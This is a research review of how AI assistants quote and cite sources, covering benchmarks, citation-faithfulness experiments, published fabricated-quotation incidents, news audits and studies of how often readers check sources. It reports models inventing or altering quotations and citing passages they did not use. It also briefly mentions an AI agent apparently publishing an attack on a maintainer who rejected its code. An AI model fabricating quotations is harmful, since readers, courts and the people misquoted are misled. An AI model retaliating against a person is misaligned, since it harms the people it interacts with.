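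Part of that gap came from the original prompt, in which the researchers asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but quotations became about 27% longer on average across the fourteen models.

Long sentences were also harder to support fully. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, and its quotations fully supported only 28.1% of those, compared with 59.3% of claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so length explains only part of the difference between the models. Designers could probably improve support by asking for shorter claims and more complete quotations.

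The questions came from the guidelines themselves, so the answers were known to be there. Clinicians' real questions may be harder to answer from the text. A claim that a guideline fully supports can still be medically wrong, because the guideline can be out of date.

The larger limitation for interface design is that the benchmark tests text without readers. The researchers describe their scoring as a simulation of how a person might verify an answer, and they include a picture of a possible interface, but no clinician used that interface in the study. The results therefore can't show whether a clinician would notice that the aspirin quotation leaves out the start date, or whether seeing a quotation would make the clinician too confident. Claude Opus 5's answers contained practically no false quotations, but about 60% of its claims included something that the accompanying quotation did not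 establish.

### Finding better quotations in the same sources

The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had already read. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the claims that went beyond their quotations, along with the relevant sections, and asked it to copy out passages that supported each claim. Software then checked that the passages were copied exactly. For Claude Opus 5, this search found support for 316 of 345 claims. Another 244 already had full support, bringing the total to 560 of 658, or 85.1%.

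The search helped Claude Haiku 4.5 much less, raising its score from 24.9% to 38.6%. The search covered only claims with an exact quotation that supported part of the claim, and many of Haiku's claims had no exact quotation.

The 85.1% may be somewhat too high because DeepSeek V4 Flash itself judged whether the new passages were sufficient, and the software rechecked only their wording. Even so, the result suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly made claims that the guidelines support but chose quotations that were too narrow. A system could run a second search like this before showing the answer.

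An interface could also show more of the source. A whole page is more likely to support a claim than one sentence from it, though the reader has to search more to find the support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the content of cited web pages supported the claims citing them 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These figures aren't directly comparable with the clinical ones because the tasks differ.

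### A source that supports an answer and a source that produced it

A search run after a model writes a claim can find a passage that fits the claim, but it can't show that the model used that passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source to produce it. A model can recall an answer from its training and attach a passage that happens to agree. The reader then sees a true statement with good evidence beside it, but can't tell where the statement came from.

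Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing facts in the sources:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again.

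If the new answer contains the false number, the model took it from the passages, but if it contains the original number, the model relied on memory, because the passages no longer include it. For example, when the researchers changed the Seljuk Empire's founding date to 1866, the model still wrote the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967", which is false but came from the cited text.

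Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four models that cited regularly attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not help readers tell which claims came from memory.

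The rates depend on how believable the false number is. In the main test, the software moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When it moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one Qwen model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for a larger one. The researchers acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence, which can be good. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false number but warned that the source looked wrong.

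An earlier version of the test exaggerated the problem because it changed the text of each passage but not the title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the true year. Correcting this lowered one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers could not tell the two kinds of claim apart. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This is a good argument about ordinary use, where the source and the memory may well agree, but it doesn't fully explain the test result, since the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. The checkers were also bad at noticing a changed date. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the number in the claim, so a simple search for the number would have caught every one.

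When a cited source supports an answer, it is good evidence for a reader who only wants to check a fact, whether the model took the answer from the source or from memory. The answer's origin matters more when the source has changed. If a guideline lowers a dose, a model that relies on memory could give the old dose and cite the new guideline. An exact quotation containing the new dose would at least show the reader the contradiction.

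The problem is probably smaller for private documents such as the library's review, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. In one Qwen model, 13.2% of claims came from memory when the model could produce the fact without any passages, and 2.9% when it could not. The study covers only numerical facts and tests citations to passages, not quotations. It includes only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

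Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added words to passages without changing the facts in them and checked whether a model's citations changed. In one example, a small Qwen model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. Added words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The model always gave the same response to the same prompt, so the added words must have caused the change.

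The researchers take this as evidence that a citation shows where the words of an answer appear rather than where the answer came from. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may arguably cite the cartoon passage once the words are in it, and they have not checked by hand how often each interpretation applies. Under either interpretation, "Heath Ledger plays the" would pass a verbatim check as a quotation from the cartoon passage, which contains nothing about the film.

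## Published cases of fabricated and altered quotations

Most models copy accurately when the source is in the prompt and the instructions ask for exact quotation. In 2026, false quotations still reached readers through a technology news site, a media executive's newsletter, a book about truth and a long list of court filings. "False quotation" here means an altered or fabricated quotation, because the people who report these cases seldom separate the two. The cases are good evidence of how the people who handle false quotations fail to catch them, but weaker evidence about visually marking quoted text, because none compares two displays and hardly anyone involved has described what the AI tool showed on screen.

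### Ars Technica's retraction

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular plotting library. An AI agent had apparently attacked him in a blog post after he rejected its code. The article presented sentences Shambaugh had not written as quotes from his blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, in which he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

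Shambaugh noticed the false quotations and complained on his blog. Ars pulled the article the same day. Two days later the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, but did not explain how they got into the article.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, explained what happened. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* and Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quote most of his statement. Edwards was adding material from Shambaugh's new post to an existing draft. He tried to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool did not process the post, he thought because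 it described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. The paraphrase went into his outline notes and then into the article as direct quotation. Edwards was in bed with a fever and did not compare his notes with the blog.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and made something up. If Edwards's account is right, though, ChatGPT had the full text, and the correct words were in the same conversation as the wrong ones.

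Nobody appears to have published the conversation, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT put the false sentences in quotation marks. If it did, software that compared them with the pasted text could have caught them in the chat window. Edwards calls the text a paraphrase, which makes it slightly more likely that ChatGPT wrote an ordinary summary and he added the quotation marks later. In that case, there was no false quotation in the chat window to catch.

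Edwards first tried a tool meant for exact extraction, though he doesn't say whether ordinary software checked its output. The tool didn't run, so a guarantee of exact quotation couldn't have helped him, and he turned to a general chatbot that offered no such guarantee. A safer tool would have opened the source page when it failed and let him copy from it.

Other people could also have caught the error, since the blog post was public and anyone could have searched it for each quotation in a minute or two. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the mistake. Pixel Envy asked whether anyone at Ars compares quotations with their sources before publication. According to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026), Ars fired Edwards, said that it had completed its review and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

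### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch, who had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, began writing a newsletter in October 2025 as the company's fellow in journalism and society. Mediahuis suspended him after NRC found false quotations in 15 of his 53 pieces in March 2026 (DutchNews, *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*, 2026). The quotations did not appear in the news articles and studies he had given as their sources, and seven of the people quoted told NRC they had never made the statements (Euronews, 2026).

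In a post called *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool to summarise reports, then wrote from the summaries without checking them. He says he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation of what people had said.

One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted disputes this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). The writer, who co-hosts a podcast called Journalism 2050, was among eight people falsely quoted in Vandermeersch's write-up of a magazine issue on the same theme. The writer searched for a remark about "immersive knowledge" that Vandermeersch had credited to them and found no trace of it. Google's AI Overviews, which place a generated answer above the search results, pointed to someone else's speech that quoted the writer on another subject. The writer concludes that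 the words could not be a paraphrase because there was no original remark to paraphrase.

On that account, at least some of the quotations were fabricated rather than altered. It is still unclear whether Vandermeersch or the language models fabricated them. He says that language models produce "irresistible quotes", which suggests that the models wrote some of them, but he also admits to presenting his own interpretations as other people's words. He doesn't say which tool produced which quotation, or whether any of the tools showed him the passages their summaries were based on.

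Vandermeersch had the reports, so software could have searched them and supplied guaranteed quotations in place of the ready-made ones. This would not have stopped him from taking a sentence from a summary and putting it in quotation marks himself. It also would not have prompted a correction, since he knew that some of the quotations were wrong before NRC published its article, and he left them in place.

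Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, found the errors by looking for the quotations in their supposed sources. Other readers of the newsletter could have done the same, at least where those sources were public. Challenging a quotation was harder for the people quoted, who first had to know that the newsletter existed and then show that they had never said the words attributed to them.

### Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

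In May 2026, five days after Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth came out, New York Times media reporter Ben Mullin asked him for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the newspaper reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum acknowledged more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations at the time, according to Scientific American. By October, he had counted 26 quotations that failed scrutiny, according to his article in Fortune, *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

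The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links, false document identifiers and quotations with no source, but the ones that "read cleanly" survived. Because this kind of editing can leave plausible fabrications in place, finding nothing suspicious in a finished book is weak evidence that its quotations are genuine.

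Rosenbaum said in his acknowledgements that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He attributes some of the false quotations to the language refinement, in which the AI "fixed" wording that it could supposedly improve. An author can paste a paragraph containing an exact quotation into a chatbot for polishing and get it back with different words inside the quotation marks. This differs from the Ars Technica case, in which someone mistook a summary for a quotation.

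A guaranteed quotation at the research stage would not have prevented this, because the change came later. The editing software would have had to lock the text between quotation marks or compare it with the source after every revision. Tracked changes might have exposed an altered quotation if the AI's edits went through the same system as the editors', but Rosenbaum doesn't say whether they did, or how many of the 26 quotations began as real ones. His example is a remark attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, which he says she never made. The new edition has different wording, which he confirmed with her, but he gives no earlier draft that would show whether AI changed a real remark or invented one.

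### False quotations in court filings

Courts provide a much longer record. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. The database labels "fabricated" material separately from "false quotes", which Pfefferkorn explains are false quotations attributed to real cases. For example, the entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabrications and only one false quotation, although the invented decisions in that case were full of bogus quotations.

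The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker, probably the same database, listed 2,203 court matters by October, 1,264 of them from 2026. There seems to be no published total for false quotations alone. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analyses 719 of the incidents and lists false quotations among the frequent types, less common than fabricated citations, but gives no figure.

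The 50 newest entries in one version of Charlotin's list, dated 22 April to 6 May 2026, allow a rough estimate:

| Who used AI | Entries | With a false quotation from a real case | With a false quotation and nothing labelled fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| People representing themselves | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| Judges, an arbitrator and others | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 5 |

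About a quarter of the entries include a false quotation from a real case. The true share may be slightly higher, because one entry has no label even though a judge in the case described quotations that looked fabricated.

Entries involving lawyers were more likely to include a false quotation (8 of 18) than those involving people representing themselves (4 of 28). This may be because lawyers can easily look up whether a case exists and stop there. But the entries cover only two weeks, and judges may read lawyers' briefs more closely.

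Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Of the 50 entries, 42 still involve something invented outright, usually a case. Both can be true because a nonexistent case is easier to catch than a false sentence attributed to a real one.

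In *Fletcher*, a trial court had penalised a lawyer for suing without investigating the client's claims. On appeal, Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, filed a reply brief in which the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Fifteen of the quotations cited real decisions, nine in all, and the other cited the opponent's brief. The fabricated quotations could look ordinary. One read, "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", and gave the name, volume and page of a 1990 Supreme Court decision.

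The brief also cited page 836 of another Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*, for two nearly identical quotations. The first described fees that "would not have been incurred but for the frivolous claim", and the second described fees that defendants "would not have incurred but for the frivolous claim". Even without looking up the decision, a careful reader might have wondered whether both quotations could be exact.

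The judges demanded an explanation about three months after Hersh filed the brief. She first replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and that some "paraphrased summaries" did not match the official text. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges checked the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. They concluded that AI had written a substantial part of the brief, if not all of it, and that she had verified nothing. They fined her $2,500.

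Two of the services Hersh named, Casetext and vLex, are AI products, but the judges never established which tool produced the quotations or what it displayed, so there is no way to know whether marking quotations in the interface would have stopped her. Checking the finished brief against the decisions and the opponent's brief could have, because both were available to her side.

Such a check has to compare the quoted words with the source. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT to improve an appeal brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the false quotations remained. In that case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The opposing lawyers also missed them, and the court found them, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New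 Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Opposing lawyers do sometimes notice fabrications, as in a trademark case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, where they found fictitious quotations attributed to eight real cases, along with 13 fake citations.

Models are better at finding altered quotations when they can look up the court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, found 95.2% of quotations in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms. But its scores across all types of error imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have to check many false alarms. A plain text comparison would raise fewer false alarms, but it needs the full text of each decision, which people without a subscription to a commercial database cannot always get.

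A party can win a case even when its lawyer's brief contains false quotations. The Fifth Circuit had already overturned the penalties in *Fletcher* when it fined Hersh. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit had likewise ruled for asylum seekers whose lawyer's opening brief contained several fabricated citations and quotations.

### How copying removes the marking

In the clearest account, Edwards describes how generated text went from the chat window into his notes and then into an article, where it appeared in quotation marks. Text from a summary ended up in Vandermeersch's newsletter in a similar way, though he doesn't mention copying and pasting. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) lists the same kind of mistake by The New York Times, which printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation.

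A coloured background or a link to the source in an interface usually disappears when someone pastes the words into a document as plain text. Quotation marks are ordinary characters, so they survive pasting, and a writer can add them at any time. They are therefore the easiest mark to keep or add by accident, even though they give readers the strongest assurance that the wording is exact. Once the text is published, nothing in it shows whether software copied a sentence from the source or a model made it up.

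Even a blunt warning can be lost when text is copied. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion, with a watermark telling readers not to cite or quote it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, still added the invented decision's full text and linked the citations in it, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image, which people could read but software could no longer process as a decision.

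To protect writers as well as readers of the chat, a designer would therefore have to address copying. The copy button on a quote block could supply the stored passage with its source and location, though this would have helped Edwards only if he had copied from such a block. A word processor could also compare every quotation with its source before publication, which would have caught his false quotations wherever they came from, provided the software had the blog post. These are inferences from how the errors happened, since nobody in these cases had such tools or reports trying them.

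### Why the cases don't give an error rate

Published cases include only the errors that someone caught, as UNC Law Library notes about court decisions, the best-documented group. Scientific American notes that court proceedings are public and lawyers face penalties for false claims, so their errors are easier to track than those in journalism, research or consultancy. Readers of an internal report might never have a reason to look for the source of a false quotation.

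Counts of court incidents also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated quotations that were exact. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 524 US incidents in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. The rise could reflect more use of AI, less care or more vigilant judges. Charlotin told Scientific American that the flow had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, which is just as hard to interpret. NRC's finding of 15 pieces out of 53 does give a rate, but only for one author whom a journalist already suspected, and it counts newsletters rather than quotations.

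Rosenbaum's editors let 26 bad quotations through, but he doesn't say how many they caught, so no one can calculate their miss rate. It would be about 12% if they caught 200 and 72% if they caught 10.

Most of the explanations come from the people responsible, who had jobs or reputations to protect. Edwards, Vandermeersch and Hersh all said they had mistaken or misused a paraphrase, which sounds more forgivable than publishing an invented quotation. The judges in Hersh's case looked for the summaries and could not find them. The chat histories would probably show what Edwards and Vandermeersch had on their screens, including any quotation marks, but neither man appears to have released them.

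## Deployed products: altered quotations, source displays and how often people check

Audits, unlike published cases, can show how often assistants misquote, because the auditors choose the questions first and then check every answer. Public broadcasters have run two audits of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, and both looked at quotations.

### The BBC and EBU audits

The BBC published the first audit in February 2025. It tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity, giving them access to its website and prompting them to use its articles where possible. Journalists rated the answers to 100 questions on seven criteria (Price, 2025, *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news*). According to the news-industry site Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the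 article.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 real audience questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of the same four assistants. In each prompt, they told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker.

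Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. From these figures, the combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity works out to roughly 10%. Just under 5% of all 2,709 answers had such a problem.

The 12% is a share of answers, not of quotations, so an answer with five quotations fails if one of them is bad. It includes exact words credited to the wrong person. It leaves out minor changes, because the accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. That definition is close to the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Masson*, so a swap like "just liked it" for "it sounded better" would probably not have counted.

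The figures of 13% and 12% don't show whether quoting improved between the audits, because the first is a share of quotations and the second a share of answers. The EBU compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, even though the second round used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had first tested in paid versions. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

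The graders worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content, and the report presenting their ratings calls for regulators to act. That could have made them strict, although they knew the source material better than outsiders. The rate of significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25% across broadcasters. The EBU acknowledges that some of the variation in ratings may come from journalists applying the scale differently. Chance probably explains much of it too, since each set of ratings included only about 46 answers with quotations.

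Both audits are old by the standards of these products. The second tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still uses the October 2025 figures, which suggests no newer round was available by July 2026.

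Most of the newer models in the clinical benchmark copied accurately, but they had the source text and instructions to quote it exactly. The news assistants had to find their own sources, and nobody asked them for verbatim quotations. The news audits are therefore closer to ordinary use. It isn't clear how much of the gap in accuracy comes from better models and how much from better instructions.

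### What the faulty quotations looked like

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer had a "Key Quotes" section with one statement from the union's general secretary and one from the city council, and it also quoted the union in the text above that section. The council's statement and the quotation above the section appear to be fabricated. Perplexity also altered the general secretary's statement. She says in the BBC article that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions".

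This is the closest the audit comes to testing special formatting. The heading set two quotations apart from the rest of the answer and made them look more authoritative, but neither was exact. Software that compared all three quotations with the cited articles would have rejected every one.

Some errors change the meaning more. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity quoted a European Parliament passage as ending with "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The passage actually ends by describing the criteria as "not up for negotiation". The altered version turns a statement about the EU's rules into a finding about Türkiye.

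ChatGPT also misquoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word, and ChatGPT probably extended the quotation marks to the whole phrase.

In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT quoted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited source contains those exact words, but the speaker was his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. To catch this error, software would have to check the speaker as well as the wording.

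The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* also lists the opposite fault, copying a source's words without quotation marks, which it calls inappropriate signposting. A journalist at the American broadcaster NPR found this in a Perplexity answer about Zelensky's clothes and thought it could amount to plagiarism. Readers of such an answer can't tell which words are the source's, even though the wording is accurate. Neither audit gives a rate for this fault, so we can't tell from them whether assistants more often misquote sources or copy them without quotation marks.

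### How products display their sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) compared the interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen in the first week of July 2025. They asked each of the nine assistants 30 questions, then catalogued the 1,517 references in the answers.

| Feature | Assistants that had it |
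|---|---|
| References within the text | 9 |
| References that respond to a click | 9 |
| Clickable web addresses | 8 |
| Previews when the mouse hovers over a reference | 7 |
| References in a sidebar | 6 |
| Numbers as markers | 5 |
| References in a footer | 5 |

Readers of all nine could therefore get from a sentence to the source meant to support it. A hover preview can save them from opening another page, but how much it helps depends on whether it shows the supporting passage or only a headline and website name. The study doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of preview.

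It also does not record whether copied words looked different from generated ones. Three assistants had a "highlight" feature, which let users select text to cite or quote but did not mark what the model had copied. It is unclear whether any widely used assistant reserves a visual style for verbatim quotations. Companies could build one, since Anthropic and Amazon already give developers the exact source text behind a citation.

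The broadcasters' journalists were unimpressed by how the assistants displayed sources. Sweden's SVT observed that none of the four assistants put sources "front and centre", and thought that making sources available without encouraging people to use them amounted to discouraging their use. Several broadcasters found that Perplexity gave too many sources to be useful. One of its answers listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text.

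### How often people open a source

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, using tracking software the participants had agreed to install. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to those pages.

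The 1% is approximate because the researchers inferred clicks from the next page each person visited. They counted only the first three cited links, so they missed anyone who expanded the list and chose another. But a cited page may also appear among the ordinary search results, and a click on it there would have counted as a click in the Overview. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, but source-checking would still be uncommon unless the error were very large.

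People also clicked on ordinary results less often on pages with an Overview (8% of visits) than on pages without one (15%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the query's length and form and for each person's habits. This doesn't prove that Overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that a short answer can settle.

Ouyang and Narechania observed twelve undergraduates using all nine systems. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but didn't tell them to look at the references. The rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest engagement, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

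These students rarely opened sources, even though their task was to judge accuracy. But 12 students are too few to establish a general rate, and the paper doesn't define its rates clearly. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the 12% is a share of references, the students opened about one source per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If it is a share of answers, they opened no sources for about seven out of eight answers.

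Surveys give higher figures. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is consistent with Pew's 1%, because someone who opens a source once a week can truthfully say they click through and still ignore nearly all the sources they see. People may also overstate how careful they are.

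None of these studies recorded whether the answers contained quotations. Readers might check a quotation more often than an ordinary sentence, because its exact wording is easy to search for, or less often, because it already looks like evidence.

### What makes people check

Checking is slow. Journalists in the EBU audit reported that checking every claim in a single answer could take several hours. A reader with only one question may still follow a link to a page that doesn't help, since 31% of the audited answers had significant sourcing problems. It is often sensible not to check the answer to an unimportant question.

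Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open-ended questions, and 11% described adjusting their trust in language models to the situation. One respondent trusted the answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% if they had to be correct. About two thirds of those who used language models recalled seeing a hallucination, and more than half of those had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. Respondents could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many well-written ones they missed.

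In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers who peer-review papers on AI or human-computer interaction. The reviewers tended to assume in-line citations were sound until something made them doubt it. They focused on citations supporting a paper's main claims and often skipped those in background sections, especially when the argument seemed reasonable. They mentioned lack of time and unfamiliar subjects, and one thought checking the literature was mainly the author's job.

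These interviews concern scholarly papers, and the reviewers came from the researchers' own contacts and their acquaintances. Readers of an AI assistant's answers might be more suspicious because there is no author with a reputation to lose, but they might also check less because they have less training and usually less at stake. If people check only when something looks wrong, as the interviews suggest, they have no reason to check a fluent false quotation that fits the surrounding argument. The false quotations that "read cleanly" to Rosenbaum's editors went unnoticed in much the same way.

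### Text that readers see without clicking

If few people open sources, what the screen shows matters more. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer containing an altered quotation, and 1% of them open the source. Even if all 100 find the original sentence and notice the change, the other 9,900 see only the assistant's version. If the interface printed the original sentence under the quotation and 5% of readers compared the two, 500 people could notice the change. The 5% is invented, and experiments would have to measure how many readers make the comparison.

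People who don't check anything also see a visible mark, so it can mislead them if it's wrong. Perplexity showed the "Key Quotes" heading to every reader of that answer, but they had to click through to the source to see the evidence against it. A designer who expects 1% of readers to open the source can't rely on them to catch false quotations.

However, click rates don't show how many people believed the answer. Someone who doesn't click may already know the facts, doubt the answer and look elsewhere, or not care whether it is true. They may also have read a preview or a passage beside the answer without moving the cursor. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that cursor movements are an incomplete measure of attention and suggest eye tracking instead.

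People who click on a source aren't necessarily checking the quotation. One reviewer interviewed by Fang and colleagues opened references mainly to learn about the research rather than to check them. Others may open a page, fail to find the quoted sentence and give up. A better display could reduce clicks while improving checking if it showed readers the source passage so they didn't have to look for it. To measure how often people miss false quotations, researchers have to give them quotations already known to be true or false and record which ones they accept.

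## Experiments comparing quoted answers with paraphrased ones

Worledge and colleagues ran the closest published comparison of quoted and reworded answers. People checked exact quotations faster than sentences a model had reworded. But the researchers planted no false quotations, so the study doesn't measure how many of them people miss.

### One question, five kinds of answer

The researchers place answers on a spectrum from copied text to free synthesis, according to how far a sentence may depart from the source quotations behind it. The table shows the five kinds of answer to one of their test questions, a request to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader. The abstractive example is invented.

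| Kind | Rule | Answer about the church |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | A list of source snippets, each about 1,000 characters long | Web passages, one of which contains the words "puts an emphasis on shared authority" |
| Quoted | Word-for-word quotations inside quotation marks, with few other words | Four quotations, one with the words "is governed by a bicameral General Convention" |
| Paraphrased | The same information as the quotations, in new words | The church is "led by a big meeting called the General Convention" |
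| Entailed | No more information than the quotations, but possibly less | The church is "like a big team that makes decisions together" |
| Abstractive | May add claims that have no citation | Might also explain what a bishop does all week |

GPT-4 did not always follow these rules. Its entailed answer about the church ends with "They work together to make sure everyone agrees" and cites the passage about shared authority. People can share authority and still outvote one another, so the sentence goes beyond its source. The sentence is also much easier for an eight-year-old to understand than the quoted answer, which leaves "bicameral" unexplained.

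### How the researchers ran the comparison

The researchers built every kind of answer from the quoted one so that all of them used the same evidence. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer ten times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. Quotations made up 82% of the words in the selected answers and averaged 14.5 words each. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer as a paraphrase, an entailed answer and an abstractive one, without seeing the snippets again.

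Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex service then searched for supporting passages. The other was Google's Gemini app, with citations from its "Double-check response" feature in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions were of four types: ordinary Google searches, the same kind of search reworded for a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. The researchers recruited 31 annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after a qualifying task and individual feedback. A month later, 14 of them checked the citations from Vertex and Gemini.

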